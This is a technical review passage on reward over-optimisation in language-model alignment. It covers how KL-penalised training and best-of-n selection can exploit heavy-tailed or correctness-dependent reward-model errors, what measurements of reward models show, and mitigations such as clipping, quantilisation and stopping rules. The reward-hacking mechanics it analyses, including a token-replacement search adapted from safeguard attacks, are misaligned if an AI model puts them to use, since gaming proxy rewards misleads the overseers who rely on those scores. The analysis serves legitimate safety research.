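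Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through an example with five possible outputs, where the reward overrates the two rarest. As β decreases, true value rises from 0.31 to a peak of about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at β = 0.05. With an even smaller β, nearly all the probability would go to the rarest output, whose true value is 0.10.

### Finite outputs and what training finds

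A real language model has only finitely many possible outputs, so Z is always finite and an optimal policy exists, but that policy can still be very bad.

Suppose one answer in a trillion triggers a glitch worth 10,000 points and all other answers score 0. At β = 500, the optimal policy triggers the glitch about once in 2,000 answers. At β = 300, it does so 99.7% of the time. The glitch becomes more likely than not when β falls below about 360, where 10,000/β equals the natural logarithm of a trillion. If a developer instead capped the KL divergence at 10 nats, the policy could trigger the glitch in up to 39% of answers.

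Wahi shows that whenever all errors lie within a range of width M, the average error can grow by at most M · √(KL/2). For M = 1 and a KL of 0.02 nats, this bound is 0.1. For the glitch, M is 10,000, so the bound at the same KL is 1,000 points, which is too loose to offer any protection.

The theorems prove that such policies exist, but training may not find them, because it learns from answers that the current policy writes. If a run sampled ten million answers from the reference policy, the chance of seeing one above 10,000 points would be one in 100,000. The chance of seeing one above 200 would be 71%, and the first row of the earlier table shows that a policy can exploit those answers with a KL divergence of 0.6 nats. With a standard Gaussian error, no policy could gain more than 1.1 units at that divergence. A heavy tail can therefore cause problems well within the range of answers that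 training samples.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their low-divergence policies are only one family of high-scoring policies. They think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow during training, which could let true value grow too. They still expect problems in several common situations.

Developers can cap the KL divergence, or adjust β to hold it near a target. For this case, Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its answers and the frequency and severity of its exploits. They argue that once rewards are large, the policy gains more by giving up quality than by exploiting less often, and that true value probably ends near the baseline.

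A calculation supports this when error and true value are independent. In the example with t = 10,000, exploits yield about 760 units of reward per nat. If true value is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, using d nats to improve quality adds √(2d) units. An optimiser that split its divergence between exploits and quality to maximise reward would stop improving quality after a gain of about 0.001 units.

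Trouble also arises if developers apply an S-shaped function to the average reward before subtracting the penalty. Beyond some point, more reward adds almost nothing, so the best policies reduce their divergence towards zero, and true value returns to the baseline. Limiting each answer's score before averaging, by contrast, prevents the problem. Policies may also reach very high proxy rewards by sacrificing features that the proxy omits, as in the resource model of the previous section.

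These arguments assume a heavy-tailed reward. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared light-tailed, but *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* predicts heavier tails when rewards come from open-ended environments. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and systems that exploit bugs in physics simulators can reach values thousands of times above normal. A person or model rating on an unlimited scale might also be tricked into giving an enormous number.

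In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made the scores from a small reward model heavy-tailed. They raised the absolute value of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which preserved the ranking of the answers. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on these scores with a KL penalty, and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true value. As the policy moved away from the reference, its training reward generally kept rising, but the stronger reward model's score rose and then collapsed.

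The experiment shows that training with a KL penalty can over-optimise a heavy-tailed reward. It does not show that training finds the policies of Theorem 1. Those policies barely differ from the reference policy, but the trained policy had moved further from it before the collapse. Raising scores to a high power also changes the relative size of ordinary scores, so the heavy tail may not be the only cause of the collapse.

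### Why best-of-n gains reward more slowly

The same change to the scores would not affect best-of-n, which uses only their ranking. Best-of-n also responds differently to heavy tails, and comparing the two methods requires knowing best-of-n's KL divergence.

The winner's position u has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of ln(n · uⁿ⁻¹) over winners. The average of ln u over winners is −1/n, which gives the earlier formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n.

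Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that this widely used formula is only an upper bound on the divergence for a language model. If a model gives just two answers, each half the time, the formula grows without limit as n increases, but the divergence never exceeds ln 2 = 0.69 nats. The formula can be badly wrong for short answers, such as a choice between options, but works well when repeated answers are rare. If no answer has a probability above δ, it overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is 0.002 nats for n = 1,000 and δ = one in a billion.

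Zhang and colleagues derive limits on reward for errors whose tails satisfy

P(|X| ≥ x) ≤ 2 · exp(−(x/K)^θ)

where K sets the scale. Gaussian tails have θ = 2, exponential tails have θ = 1, and values below 1 allow heavy tails. They prove that the average reward of best-of-n grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ). With θ = 0.5, for example, it grows at most like (ln n)².

This bound does not apply to power laws, because their tails are too heavy. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) calculates that if P(X > x) falls like x^(−a), the typical highest of n scores grows like n^(1/a). The table gives the average highest error for three distributions.

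| Draws | KL divergence (at most) | Gaussian | P(X > x) = exp(−√x) | P(X > x) = 1/x³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 29 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 97 | 29 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 4.9 | 209 | 135 |

Under Gaussian error, best-of-n gains nearly as much as any policy could at the same KL divergence. Best-of-100 gains 2.5 units at 3.6 nats, and no policy could gain more than 2.7 at that divergence. Under the power law, best-of-n needs about 1,800 draws and 6.5 nats to gain the 15 units that the policy from Theorem 1 gains at 0.02 nats.

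The difference arises because best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as probable as before, while the policy from Theorem 1 makes its exploits a billion times as probable. KL divergence takes the logarithm of the factor by which each answer's probability changes and averages it over the policy's answers, so a factor of a billion adds little to the KL divergence if it applies to only one answer in 1,000.

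Zhang and colleagues therefore measure change by the Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1:

D_α(π ‖ π₀) = ln E_π[(π/π₀)^(α−1)]/(α − 1)

Rényi divergence averages a power of the factor by which the policy changes an output's probability, instead of the factor's logarithm, so rare but huge increases count heavily. At order 2, the divergence is 13.8 nats for the policy from Theorem 1 and 6.8 nats for best-of-1,800. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence limits the proxy reward for any θ above 0.

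Their theorem leaves out power laws, but if the error has a finite standard deviation σ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain at order 2 to σ · √(e^(D₂) − 1). Under the error distribution 1/x³, a limit of 0.02 nats would then allow a gain of at most 0.12 units. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) finds that under a limit on the chi-squared divergence, which equals e^(D₂) − 1, the exponent of a power-law tail can at worst halve. The tail 1/x³ could then become 1/x^1.5, which still has a finite mean.

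Best-of-n loses this protection if the selector uses it only occasionally. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a selector takes the highest of n scores with probability c/ln n and otherwise picks at random. For c = 1, the mutual information between the scores and the choice, which is also a KL divergence, stays below 1 nat however large n is. Under the error distribution exp(−√x), the average gain is about 10 units for n = 10,000 and 15 for n = 1,000,000, and it keeps growing with n. Like the policy from Theorem 1, this selector usually makes ordinary choices and occasionally makes an extreme one.

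Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart effects for these tails, but their bounds apply to the proxy reward, not to true value. The limit theorem of Gui and colleagues implies that true value returns to baseline when the error has an exp(−√x) tail. If right and wrong answers are equally common and both have this error distribution, the winner of 10,000 draws typically scores around 97, and an answer with that score is right with probability 0.51.

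## What measurements of reward models show about their errors

Under the theorems, over-optimisation against a learned reward model can come from heavy-tailed error, light-tailed error whose density is not log-concave, or error that depends on true value. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to measure the scores of actual reward models and, where possible, compare them with true values.

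### Over-optimisation against a gold reward model

The standard experiment comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. Human judgements at every level of optimisation would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score stands for true value, and the error is the proxy score minus the gold score.

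For both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and then fell as the proxy score increased. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and R is the gain in gold score, the fitted curves are

best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·ln d)

with separate values of α and β for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the baseline at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to the baseline at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The decline is slow at first. At twice the KL divergence of the peak, best-of-n has lost 17% of its greatest gain and reinforcement learning 8%.

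The bend in the best-of-n curve (a positive β) rules out a jointly Gaussian model of true value and error, whether or not the two are correlated. Under that model, the gold score would follow an almost straight line in d, because the highest of n Gaussian scores is on average between 1.28·d and 1.36·d standard deviations above the mean for every n from 2 to a million.

The curve also falls below the baseline, which independent error could never cause. But this part of the curve is an extrapolation that no best-of-n experiment could check. If the curve peaked at 6 nats, or about 1,100 draws, it would cross the baseline at 24 nats, or about 70 billion draws. The slope of the reinforcement-learning formula becomes infinite as d approaches zero. If the gold scores are Gaussian under the reference policy, no policy can gain more than a fixed multiple of d, so the formula must fail for very small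 d.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise the proxy, but the two methods looked similar when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count, so the researchers could predict the gold score that a proxy of a given size would reach. Larger policies started from better answers and gained less from optimisation. The gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for larger policies, and their gold scores peaked at a similar KL divergence, although a more capable policy might be expected to exploit a proxy more.

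The design measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, so it cannot detect errors that both models share, such as scoring long answers too highly.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same design with newer models. Its gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and its proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. It varies M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, from 600 to 300,000. A formula based on √(log M) fits well across proxy sizes, levels of noise in the preferences, and optimisation methods. Gains from more data are therefore very slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. This result concerns how much data a proxy needs, and does not show whether the gold score falls as optimisation gets stronger.

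### Testing scores for heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues used two standard tools to test whether the scores of two open reward models have heavy tails. The models were Starling 7B-alpha and a small model based on Pythia 1.4B.

A Q–Q plot shows each score in a sample against the value a reference distribution would give at the same rank. If the points form a straight line, the sample has the shape of the reference distribution. When the reference is an exponential distribution, the points bend downwards at the upper end for a light tail such as the Gaussian's, and rise ever more steeply, without limit, for a heavy tail.

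The Hill estimator measures how quickly a tail falls, on the assumption that it is a power law. It takes the k highest scores and averages the logarithm of each one's ratio to the next score below them:

H = (1/k) · Σ ln(x₍ᵢ₎/x₍ₖ₊₁₎)

where x₍₁₎ is the highest score and the sum runs from i = 1 to k. If the tail falls like x^(−a), H is close to 1/a for any small enough k. For a light tail, H keeps shrinking as k gets smaller, so an analyst plots H against k and looks for a level stretch. The table gives the values that H would approach in very large samples.

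| Scores used | Gaussian | Power law 1/x³ | Same power law, with 10 added to every score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Top 1% | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The last column shows a problem with using the estimator on reward models. Developers usually train these models on comparisons, so the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. Adding a constant to every score leaves the comparisons unchanged but changes H. At the top 1%, the shifted power law has the same H as the Gaussian. Only the trend further out distinguishes them, but the top 0.1% of a sample of 30,000 is just 30 scores.

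Kwa and colleagues first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The Pythia model's scores were approximately normal. Starling's scores had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and an outlier on the exponential plot could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was around 0.20 for the higher scores, which would correspond to a tail like 1/x⁵, but it fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues judged Starling's plots consistent with either a light or a heavy tail.

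Random tokens are nothing like the text a reference policy writes, so Starling also scored 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 2 7B-chat. These scores were approximately normal, with a longer tail on the low side. The Hill estimate never stabilised and the exponential plot bent downwards, so the scores looked light-tailed for a realistic reference policy.

A sample of 16,000 contains almost no information about answers much rarer than one in 16,000. To study rarer answers, the researchers ran a search that repeatedly replaces tokens in a text to raise its score, adapted from a method for attacking the safeguards of language models. The best text it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own answers. But Llama would write that text with a probability of only about e^(−1340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of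 13.35 nats and would raise the average reward by only 0.026 points. A policy with the same divergence could instead produce only the top one in 630,000 of Llama's answers, which would score at least 4.7 standard deviations above average if the scores remained normally distributed that far out.

The search found no easy way to exploit Starling like the one a heavy tail would provide. This is evidence that none exists, but not proof, because the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

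### Why light-tailed scores did not prevent over-optimisation

These measurements are hard to reconcile with the decline in gold score that Gao and colleagues saw. If error is light-tailed and independent of true value, the theorems of Kwa and colleagues imply that more optimisation keeps helping. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error depends on true value.

They also suggest that a better search might have found heavy tails in the open reward models, or that the reward models at OpenAI, where Gao's team worked, might have had heavy-tailed errors even though the open ones did not. A third possibility, the earlier mixture of a narrow Gaussian error with a rare, wide one, needs neither dependence nor heavy tails. If the wide component is rare enough, a sample of 16,000 scores would look Gaussian.

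Kwa and colleagues used an artificial error to show that heavy-tailed error can produce over-optimisation in training. They treated a reward model's score as the true value and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They trained a language model with one billion parameters on the sum, which served as the proxy reward, and adjusted the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, it produced a very large number of "the"s, and the proxy reward passed one billion. Like the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, this one cannot explain a decline under reward models whose scores look normally distributed.

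Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations using scores alone. They also need to know which high-scoring answers are good, which they can find out for tasks with checkable answers.

### Failures in code generation

Gui and colleagues analysed PPE, a public dataset released in 2024, in which four language models wrote 32 answers to each prompt. The prompts cover five tasks, with about 500 prompts per task. The tasks are competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction-following and short Python programs. Because each answer's correctness is known, they could measure the result of best-of-n directly for 13 learned reward models on each task, which gives 65 combinations of reward model and task.

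For each combination, they computed a tail reading, which is the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring answers minus the share among all 32. The reading was positive in 59 combinations. The six negative readings all came from MBPP+, the Python task.

The table lists those six. Rank accuracy is the chance that the reward model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one. The loss is how far the share of correct answers falls from the best n to n = 32.

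| Reward model | Tail reading | Rank accuracy | Best n | Loss at n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | −0.157 | 0.387 | 1 | 0.165 |
| InternLM2-7B | −0.114 | 0.452 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Nemotron-340B | −0.068 | 0.477 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | −0.039 | 0.464 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −0.028 | 0.514 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Eurus-7B | −0.014 | 0.537 | 2 | 0.059 |

Where the best n is 1, using the reward model to choose among two or more samples does worse than choosing one at random. A developer who used Starling-7B to pick the best of 32 programs would get a working one 16.5 percentage points less often than by taking the first program generated. Starling is also one of the two reward models whose scores Kwa's team tested, and its scores on Llama's text looked normally distributed.

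If error were independent of true value, the top four answers could not be worse on average than all 32, and correct answers would outscore incorrect ones more than half the time. Neither is true of Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, and their losses are too large to be sampling noise. Their errors on Python programs must therefore depend on whether the program is correct.

Only Eurus-7B meets Gui and colleagues' strict definition of over-optimisation, in which performance rises, peaks, and then falls by a statistically reliable amount. It peaks at n = 2, and the 95% interval for its loss runs from 0.018 to 0.100. Because its rank accuracy is 0.537, the second draw can have added at most about two percentage points, so Eurus probably also ended below a random choice. In the other cases, the reward model ranks programs badly even in ordinary comparisons, so "over-optimisation" is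 a misleading name for the failure.

Incorrect programs with high scores looked more polished than other incorrect programs. They were about 13% longer, with three more lines, and were slightly more likely to be valid Python and to document the function they defined. They were also 13 percentage points more likely to come with an explanation outside the code, but 13 points less likely to contain examples or tests. This pattern is consistent with a reward model whose scores depend on presentation, but it is only a correlation, because nobody altered these features to see whether the scores changed.

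The errors also depended on which model wrote the programs. For Eurus-7B, the tail reading was +0.130 and the loss was 0.011 on programs by Llama 3 8B, while the tail reading was −0.127 and the loss was 0.178 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The other five reward models in the table also had positive readings for some writers and negative ones for others. A developer who tests a reward model on one language model's answers therefore cannot assume that the result holds for another's.

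The number of failures depends slightly on how the tail is defined. Using the top two answers adds one failure, on the science questions, and using the top eight removes Eurus-7B from the failures. To check that the method can find failures outside code, Gui and colleagues included a deliberately crude scorer that rewards verbosity, and it had negative readings on all five tasks.

The data do not show that the remaining 59 combinations are safe. With only 32 answers per prompt, they cannot reveal a defect confined to a much smaller top fraction of scores. The dataset may also not represent newer reward models or the longer programs that developers now ask language models to write.

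### The same answers with a different input

In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues had four reward models score each answer twice, once with the question and once without it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, wrote 256 answers to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 and to each of 1,319 simpler word problems in GSM8K. When the reward models saw the question, none of the eight combinations of reward model and task showed a reliable decline up to 256 draws.

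Without the question, Tulu-3 8B on MATH-500 was the only one that did. The obvious explanation is that a reward model can't judge an answer without knowing the question. Two controls tested this. The first replaced the question with the fixed text "[Question omitted]", and the second paired each answer with a question from a different problem.

| Input to Tulu-3 8B | Rank accuracy | Top 1% compared with average | Best n | Loss at n = 256 |
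|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 0.741 | +0.054 | 64 | 0.005 |
| Answer alone | 0.581 | −0.031 | 4 | 0.060 |
| Question masked | 0.698 | +0.049 | 96 | 0.008 |
| Wrong question | 0.613 | +0.023 | 16 | 0.010 |

Only the loss in the second row is statistically reliable. The masked-question input contained no more information about the problem than the answer-only input, yet Tulu performed close to normally on it, so the missing question cannot by itself explain the failure. The answer-only input also presented the answer as a user message instead of an assistant reply. This change of role is the likely remaining cause, although the controls do not isolate it.

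In the answer-only condition, the highest-scoring answers were shorter than the rest, so length does not explain the failure either. They also contained fewer equations and were less likely to give a final answer in the required form.

The failure also started well below the extreme tail. The best number of draws, calculated exactly, was three, which places the turn in the calibration curve near the 75th percentile of scores. The top 1% of answers were reliably worse than average, so Tulu's errors in this condition must have depended on correctness. Because the candidates had not changed, this dependence came from how the reward model scored them.

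A second reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B, performed better. Its accuracy barely changed when it was given only the answer, and its best-of-n curve was still rising at 256 draws. When it was given the wrong question, the 1% of answers it scored highest were hardly better than average (+0.005), but the decline after eight draws was within sampling error.

### Spread among right and wrong answers

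Yano and colleagues used far more answers per problem, with 10,000 for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems came from mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming. They scored the answers with six recent reward models, all near the top of the public test RewardBench 2. For each n, they simulated best-of-n 1,000 times by sampling from the 10,000 answers.

In 89% of problem instances, correct answers had the higher average score. They led by at least one point in 73%, while incorrect answers led by that much in only 3.5%. But the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. With Gaussian scores, this combination makes best-of-n improve at first and eventually fail. The main exception was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B, which was also the only one of Gui's four reward models whose performance on MATH-500 kept rising up to 256 draws when it was given the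 question.

In the simulations, some best-of-n curves fell at high n, especially with the reward model RAMO-Llama3.1-8B. Others rose slowly or levelled off. A selector that always recognised a correct answer kept improving, so the gap between it and the reward models often widened with n.

The difference in spread is weaker evidence of frequent reward hacking in practice than Yano and colleagues suggest, because a standard deviation depends on low scores as well as high ones. Incorrect answers include garbled or unfinished text that a reward model may score very low. Such answers increase the spread but never get the highest score. Even when the upper tail is also wider, the decline may begin only after thousands of draws.

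This also helps to reconcile their conclusion with the rarity of failures in Gui's data. Gui's team looked for declines within 32 or 256 draws, using averages over hundreds of prompts. Such an average can rise while the curves for some problems fall. A larger spread among incorrect answers suggests that declines could appear at higher n, so both findings can be true of the same reward model.

### Why the tail of the scores does not reveal the tail of the errors

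Kwa and colleagues measured the distribution of scores, U, and treated its light tail as a strong indication that the error, X, is light-tailed. If X is independent of true value, this inference is sound. Choose a level m that at least half of all true values exceed. Then

P(U > t) ≥ ½ · P(X > t − m)

so a heavy tail in the error would show up in the scores. But their own explanation of the puzzle is that error and true value are dependent, and in that case the inequality can fail. An answer with an error of 1,000 points and a true value of −1,000 has a score of 0, and nothing about that score looks unusual. Kwa's team acknowledge that heavy tails in X and V could cancel in this way, but think it unlikely. Such answers would also be harmless under selection, because they don't get high scores.

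Dependence between the error and the true value V causes a more serious problem, even when the error's tail is known. Suppose half of a model's answers are right (V = 1) and half are wrong (V = 0). Both groups' scores are Gaussian with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 in one group and 2 in the other. Of the answers that score above 4, 99.9% are right if the right answers have the wider spread, and 99.9% are wrong if the wrong answers do. The combined scores have the same distribution in both cases, and the errors are light-tailed in both because they differ from the scores by at most one point. A developer therefore could not use a Q–Q plot or Hill estimate of the scores to tell which reward model to trust.

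A heavy tail in the scores is equally ambiguous. Yano and colleagues point out that best-of-n can keep improving with heavy-tailed scores, as long as correct answers dominate the upper tail. Best-of-n also uses only the ranks of the scores, so taking the exponential of normally distributed scores would make them heavy-tailed without changing which answers are selected.

Some methods nevertheless rely on score tails, because a deployed system usually has no labels. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates a tail for each prompt and uses it to set how strongly to favour the highest scores. It rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, assumes that the chance of a score within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ), and estimates κ with a version of the Hill estimator. Under this assumption, the share of answers within 0.01 of the maximum is one in 100 million for κ = 0.25, 1% for κ = 1 and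 32% for κ = 4.

Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail, meaning that many answers score near the top of a limited scale. In the theorems on Goodhart's law, the danger comes from a few scores far above the rest, so estimates of κ cannot confirm or contradict the finding that reward models have light-tailed scores. Like any method that uses only scores, estimating κ also cannot show whether the answers near the top are good or bad.

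Gui and colleagues tested how informative the tails of the scores are in practice. They split the prompts for each of the 65 combinations of model and task into two halves. They used each half in turn to choose a limit on the number of draws, then tested on the other half whether the limit helped. The limit produced a reliable gain in nine of the 130 tests, eight of them on the Python task. They then examined which measurement on the half used to choose the limit best predicted those nine gains.

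The table reports the AUC, which is the probability that a measurement ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Average precision is a stricter test when positive cases are rare, and random guessing would score about 0.07 here.

| Measurement | Needs correctness labels | AUC (95% interval) | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
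| Tail reading | Yes | 0.983 (0.954–0.998) | 0.825 |
| Rank accuracy | Yes | 0.972 (0.927–0.995) | 0.747 |
| Spread of the score tail | No | 0.355 (0.133–0.589) | 0.057 |

The spread of the score tail did no better than guessing. Its AUC was below 0.5, but the interval included 0.5, so a wide tail is not evidence of safety either. The test does not cover every score-based method. It omits Best-of-Tails because the dataset lacked the normalised scores that method needs.

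The tail reading and rank accuracy both worked well, and the difference between them is within sampling error. The reward models with bad tails in this dataset also had poor rank accuracy, so rank accuracy alone would have identified nearly all of them, although in theory a reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still fail at the top. With only nine positive cases, the precision figures are very uncertain. Both measures predicted the size of the gain much less well, with a rank correlation of about 0.25 across all 130 tests.

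## Methods for limiting over-optimisation

To limit over-optimisation, a developer can change the scores, reduce the selection pressure, increase the penalty for favouring rare answers, or lower scores that look unreliable. These methods differ mainly in what the developer has to know beforehand.

### Bounding and clipping the score

The developer can pass each score through an S-shaped function that levels off at a maximum, or clip it by replacing any score above a cap with the cap itself. Either change removes the heavy upper tail that makes a KL penalty ineffective. Under the power-law error 1/x³, a policy that exploited the reward model in one answer per 1,000 gained about 15 units of reward at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. With scores clipped at 10, the same exploits add less than 0.01 units. At β = 1, the penalty then exceeds the gain, so the policy scores lower on the training objective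 than the reference policy.

An S-shaped function does not change which answer best-of-n picks, because it preserves the order of the scores and best-of-n uses only their order. Clipping does affect the choice, because all answers above the cap tie for first place. Once n is large enough that some answer nearly always exceeds the cap, best-of-n picks at random among the answers above it, and drawing more makes no difference. In the maths example with power-law error, a cap of 2 holds the share of right answers at 89% with ten draws or a million. Without the cap, the share falls back to about 51% after a million draws.

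Clipping has the same effect in training. As β falls towards zero, the optimal policy drops every answer that scores below the cap and keeps the rest in their original proportions. Under both procedures, a cap turns hard optimisation into threshold selection at c, and a badly placed cap gives poor results. In the maths example, a cap of 10 would let the share of right answers fall to 58%. If the errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 2 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones, a cap of 4 would let it fall to 6%. One cap may also suit some prompts and not others, because typical scores differ between prompts.

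Clipping also removes real differences between the best candidates. Suppose the scores contain no error and the probability that a candidate's true value exceeds x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. The best of a million candidates then has an average true value of 135. If scores are capped at 10, about 1,000 candidates tie for first place, and a random choice among them has an average true value of 15.

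### Quantilisation

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed an agent that ranks its actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q. This is threshold selection with the fraction fixed in advance. Taylor argued for it mainly as a way to limit the risk of rare disasters that the estimated value fails to reflect.

Let c(y) be the cost of answer y, which can be anything that is never negative. A quantiliser gives no probability to answers outside the top fraction and multiplies the probability of those inside by 1/q. So no answer becomes more than 1/q times as probable as before, and

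E_q[c] = Σ π_q(y) · c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(y) · c(y) = E_π₀[c]/q

If one reference answer in a million does 1,000 units of damage, the expected damage per reference answer is 0.001 units. With q = 1%, the expected damage is at most 0.1 units, even if the damaging answer has the highest score. The bound requires no labels and no assumption about tails or dependence.

Best-of-n satisfies the same bound with n in place of 1/q, because it can make an answer at most n times as probable. But a quantiliser gets the highest proxy score possible under such a limit, because it gives all the permitted extra probability to the top-ranked answers. With a limit of 100, the quantiliser's choice is on average at the 99.5th percentile of scores, compared with the 99th for best-of-100.

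The bound is weak when bad answers are common. If 1% of reference answers are wrong, a quantiliser with q = 10% could be wrong up to 10% of the time. If half are wrong, it could always be wrong. The factor of 1/q also compounds when an agent quantilises each step separately. Over ten steps with q = 10%, a harmful sequence of actions could become ten billion times as probable.

The public PPE data analysed by Gui and colleagues allow a practical test of quantilisation. Choosing at random among the four highest-scoring of 32 answers is approximately quantilisation with q = 1/8, and the tail reading in the previous section is its gain over a random answer. That gain was negative only in the six failures on Python programs. Four of those six reward models did best at n = 1. For these four, quantilisation lost between 4 and 16 percentage points compared with a random choice, while best-of-32 lost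 between 4.5 and 17. A milder selection rule therefore barely helped where the whole upper part of the ranking was bad.

### Choosing the number of draws with labels

A developer who knows which answers are correct on a sample of prompts can look for the best n directly. Gui and colleagues used this method to set the limits on n described in the previous section. If the tail reading was negative on the half of the prompts used for choosing n, they picked the n between 1 and 32 that worked best on that half. Otherwise they kept n = 32.

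They compared the rule with softened selection, which draws 32 answers and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the answer's position in the ranking. With λ = 0, all 32 answers are equally likely, and a larger λ makes the top-ranked answer more likely. They chose λ on the same half of the prompts. The table gives the gain over best-of-32 on the other half, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

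| Combinations | Budget cap | Softened selection |
|---|---|---|
| All 65 | 0.85 (0.19 to 1.68) | 0.68 (−0.03 to 1.56) |
| Six with negative tail readings | 9.2 (5.2 to 13.8) | 9.2 (5.1 to 13.4) |

The six failing combinations account for essentially all of the cap's overall gain. In four of them, the cap recovered the entire loss from best-of-32, which means the rule set n = 1 and the reward model had no effect. The cap and softened selection do not differ reliably. By subtraction, softened selection lost about 0.2 points on the other 59 combinations, perhaps because even its strongest setting picks the top answer only about 87% of the time.

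Like any best-of-n test, a budget cap is reliable only for the numbers of draws and the language model that the labelled sample covers.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose a related method called HedgeTune, which works for any selection rule with an adjustable strength. It takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to ranks, and solves for the strength at which expected true value stops changing. For best-of-n, the logarithm of the winner's density n·uⁿ⁻¹ changes with n at the rate 1/n + ln u, so the equation to solve is

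E[V · (1/n + ln u)] = 0

where the average is over winners. Khalaf and colleagues report that tuned selection clearly outperformed ordinary best-of-n in their experiments.

They justify the method with a theorem that true value either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once as selection strength increases. They state this for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. For example, if answers are right only when they score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, the chance that the highest-scoring of n answers is right rises to 61% at n = 3, falls to 5% at about n = 45, and then climbs towards 100%. The equation has a solution near each turn, and the second is close to the worst choice of n. The theorem holds if the calibration curve turns only once. In other cases, a developer should compute the whole curve before trusting a solution.

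Khalaf and colleagues also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with the result. Averaging n·uⁿ⁻¹ over this random n gives the winner's position the density

(μu + 1) · e^(μ(u − 1))

This is close to the exponential weighting that KL-penalised training would produce if the reward were the answer's rank on a scale from 0 to 1. When both have the same average rank, their KL divergences from the reference policy differ by at most 0.007 nats. Ordinary best-of-n is already within about 0.02 nats of the optimum, so the practical advantage is that μ can vary continuously, while n must be a whole number.

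Khalaf and colleagues describe Best-of-Poisson as an approximation to RLHF without retraining. This description is accurate only for a reward based on ranks, which is bounded and so cannot have a heavy tail. Training on the raw scores can give a very different policy. Best-of-Poisson can also over-optimise a bad ranking, so its parameter μ needs tuning, just as n does in best-of-n.

### Stopping without labels

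Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. After each new answer, the rule fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the scores for that prompt and treats the component with the higher mean as the right answers. It allows stopping only if the lower-mean component has the wider spread, which is the condition for an eventual decline. Sampling then stops once the number of draws is at least 32 and has reached the estimated turnover scale.

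The table shows the share of right answers on the problems where Yano and colleagues found reward hacking.

| Reward model | 32 draws | Up to 8,192, no stopping | Up to 8,192, with stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-RB2 | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

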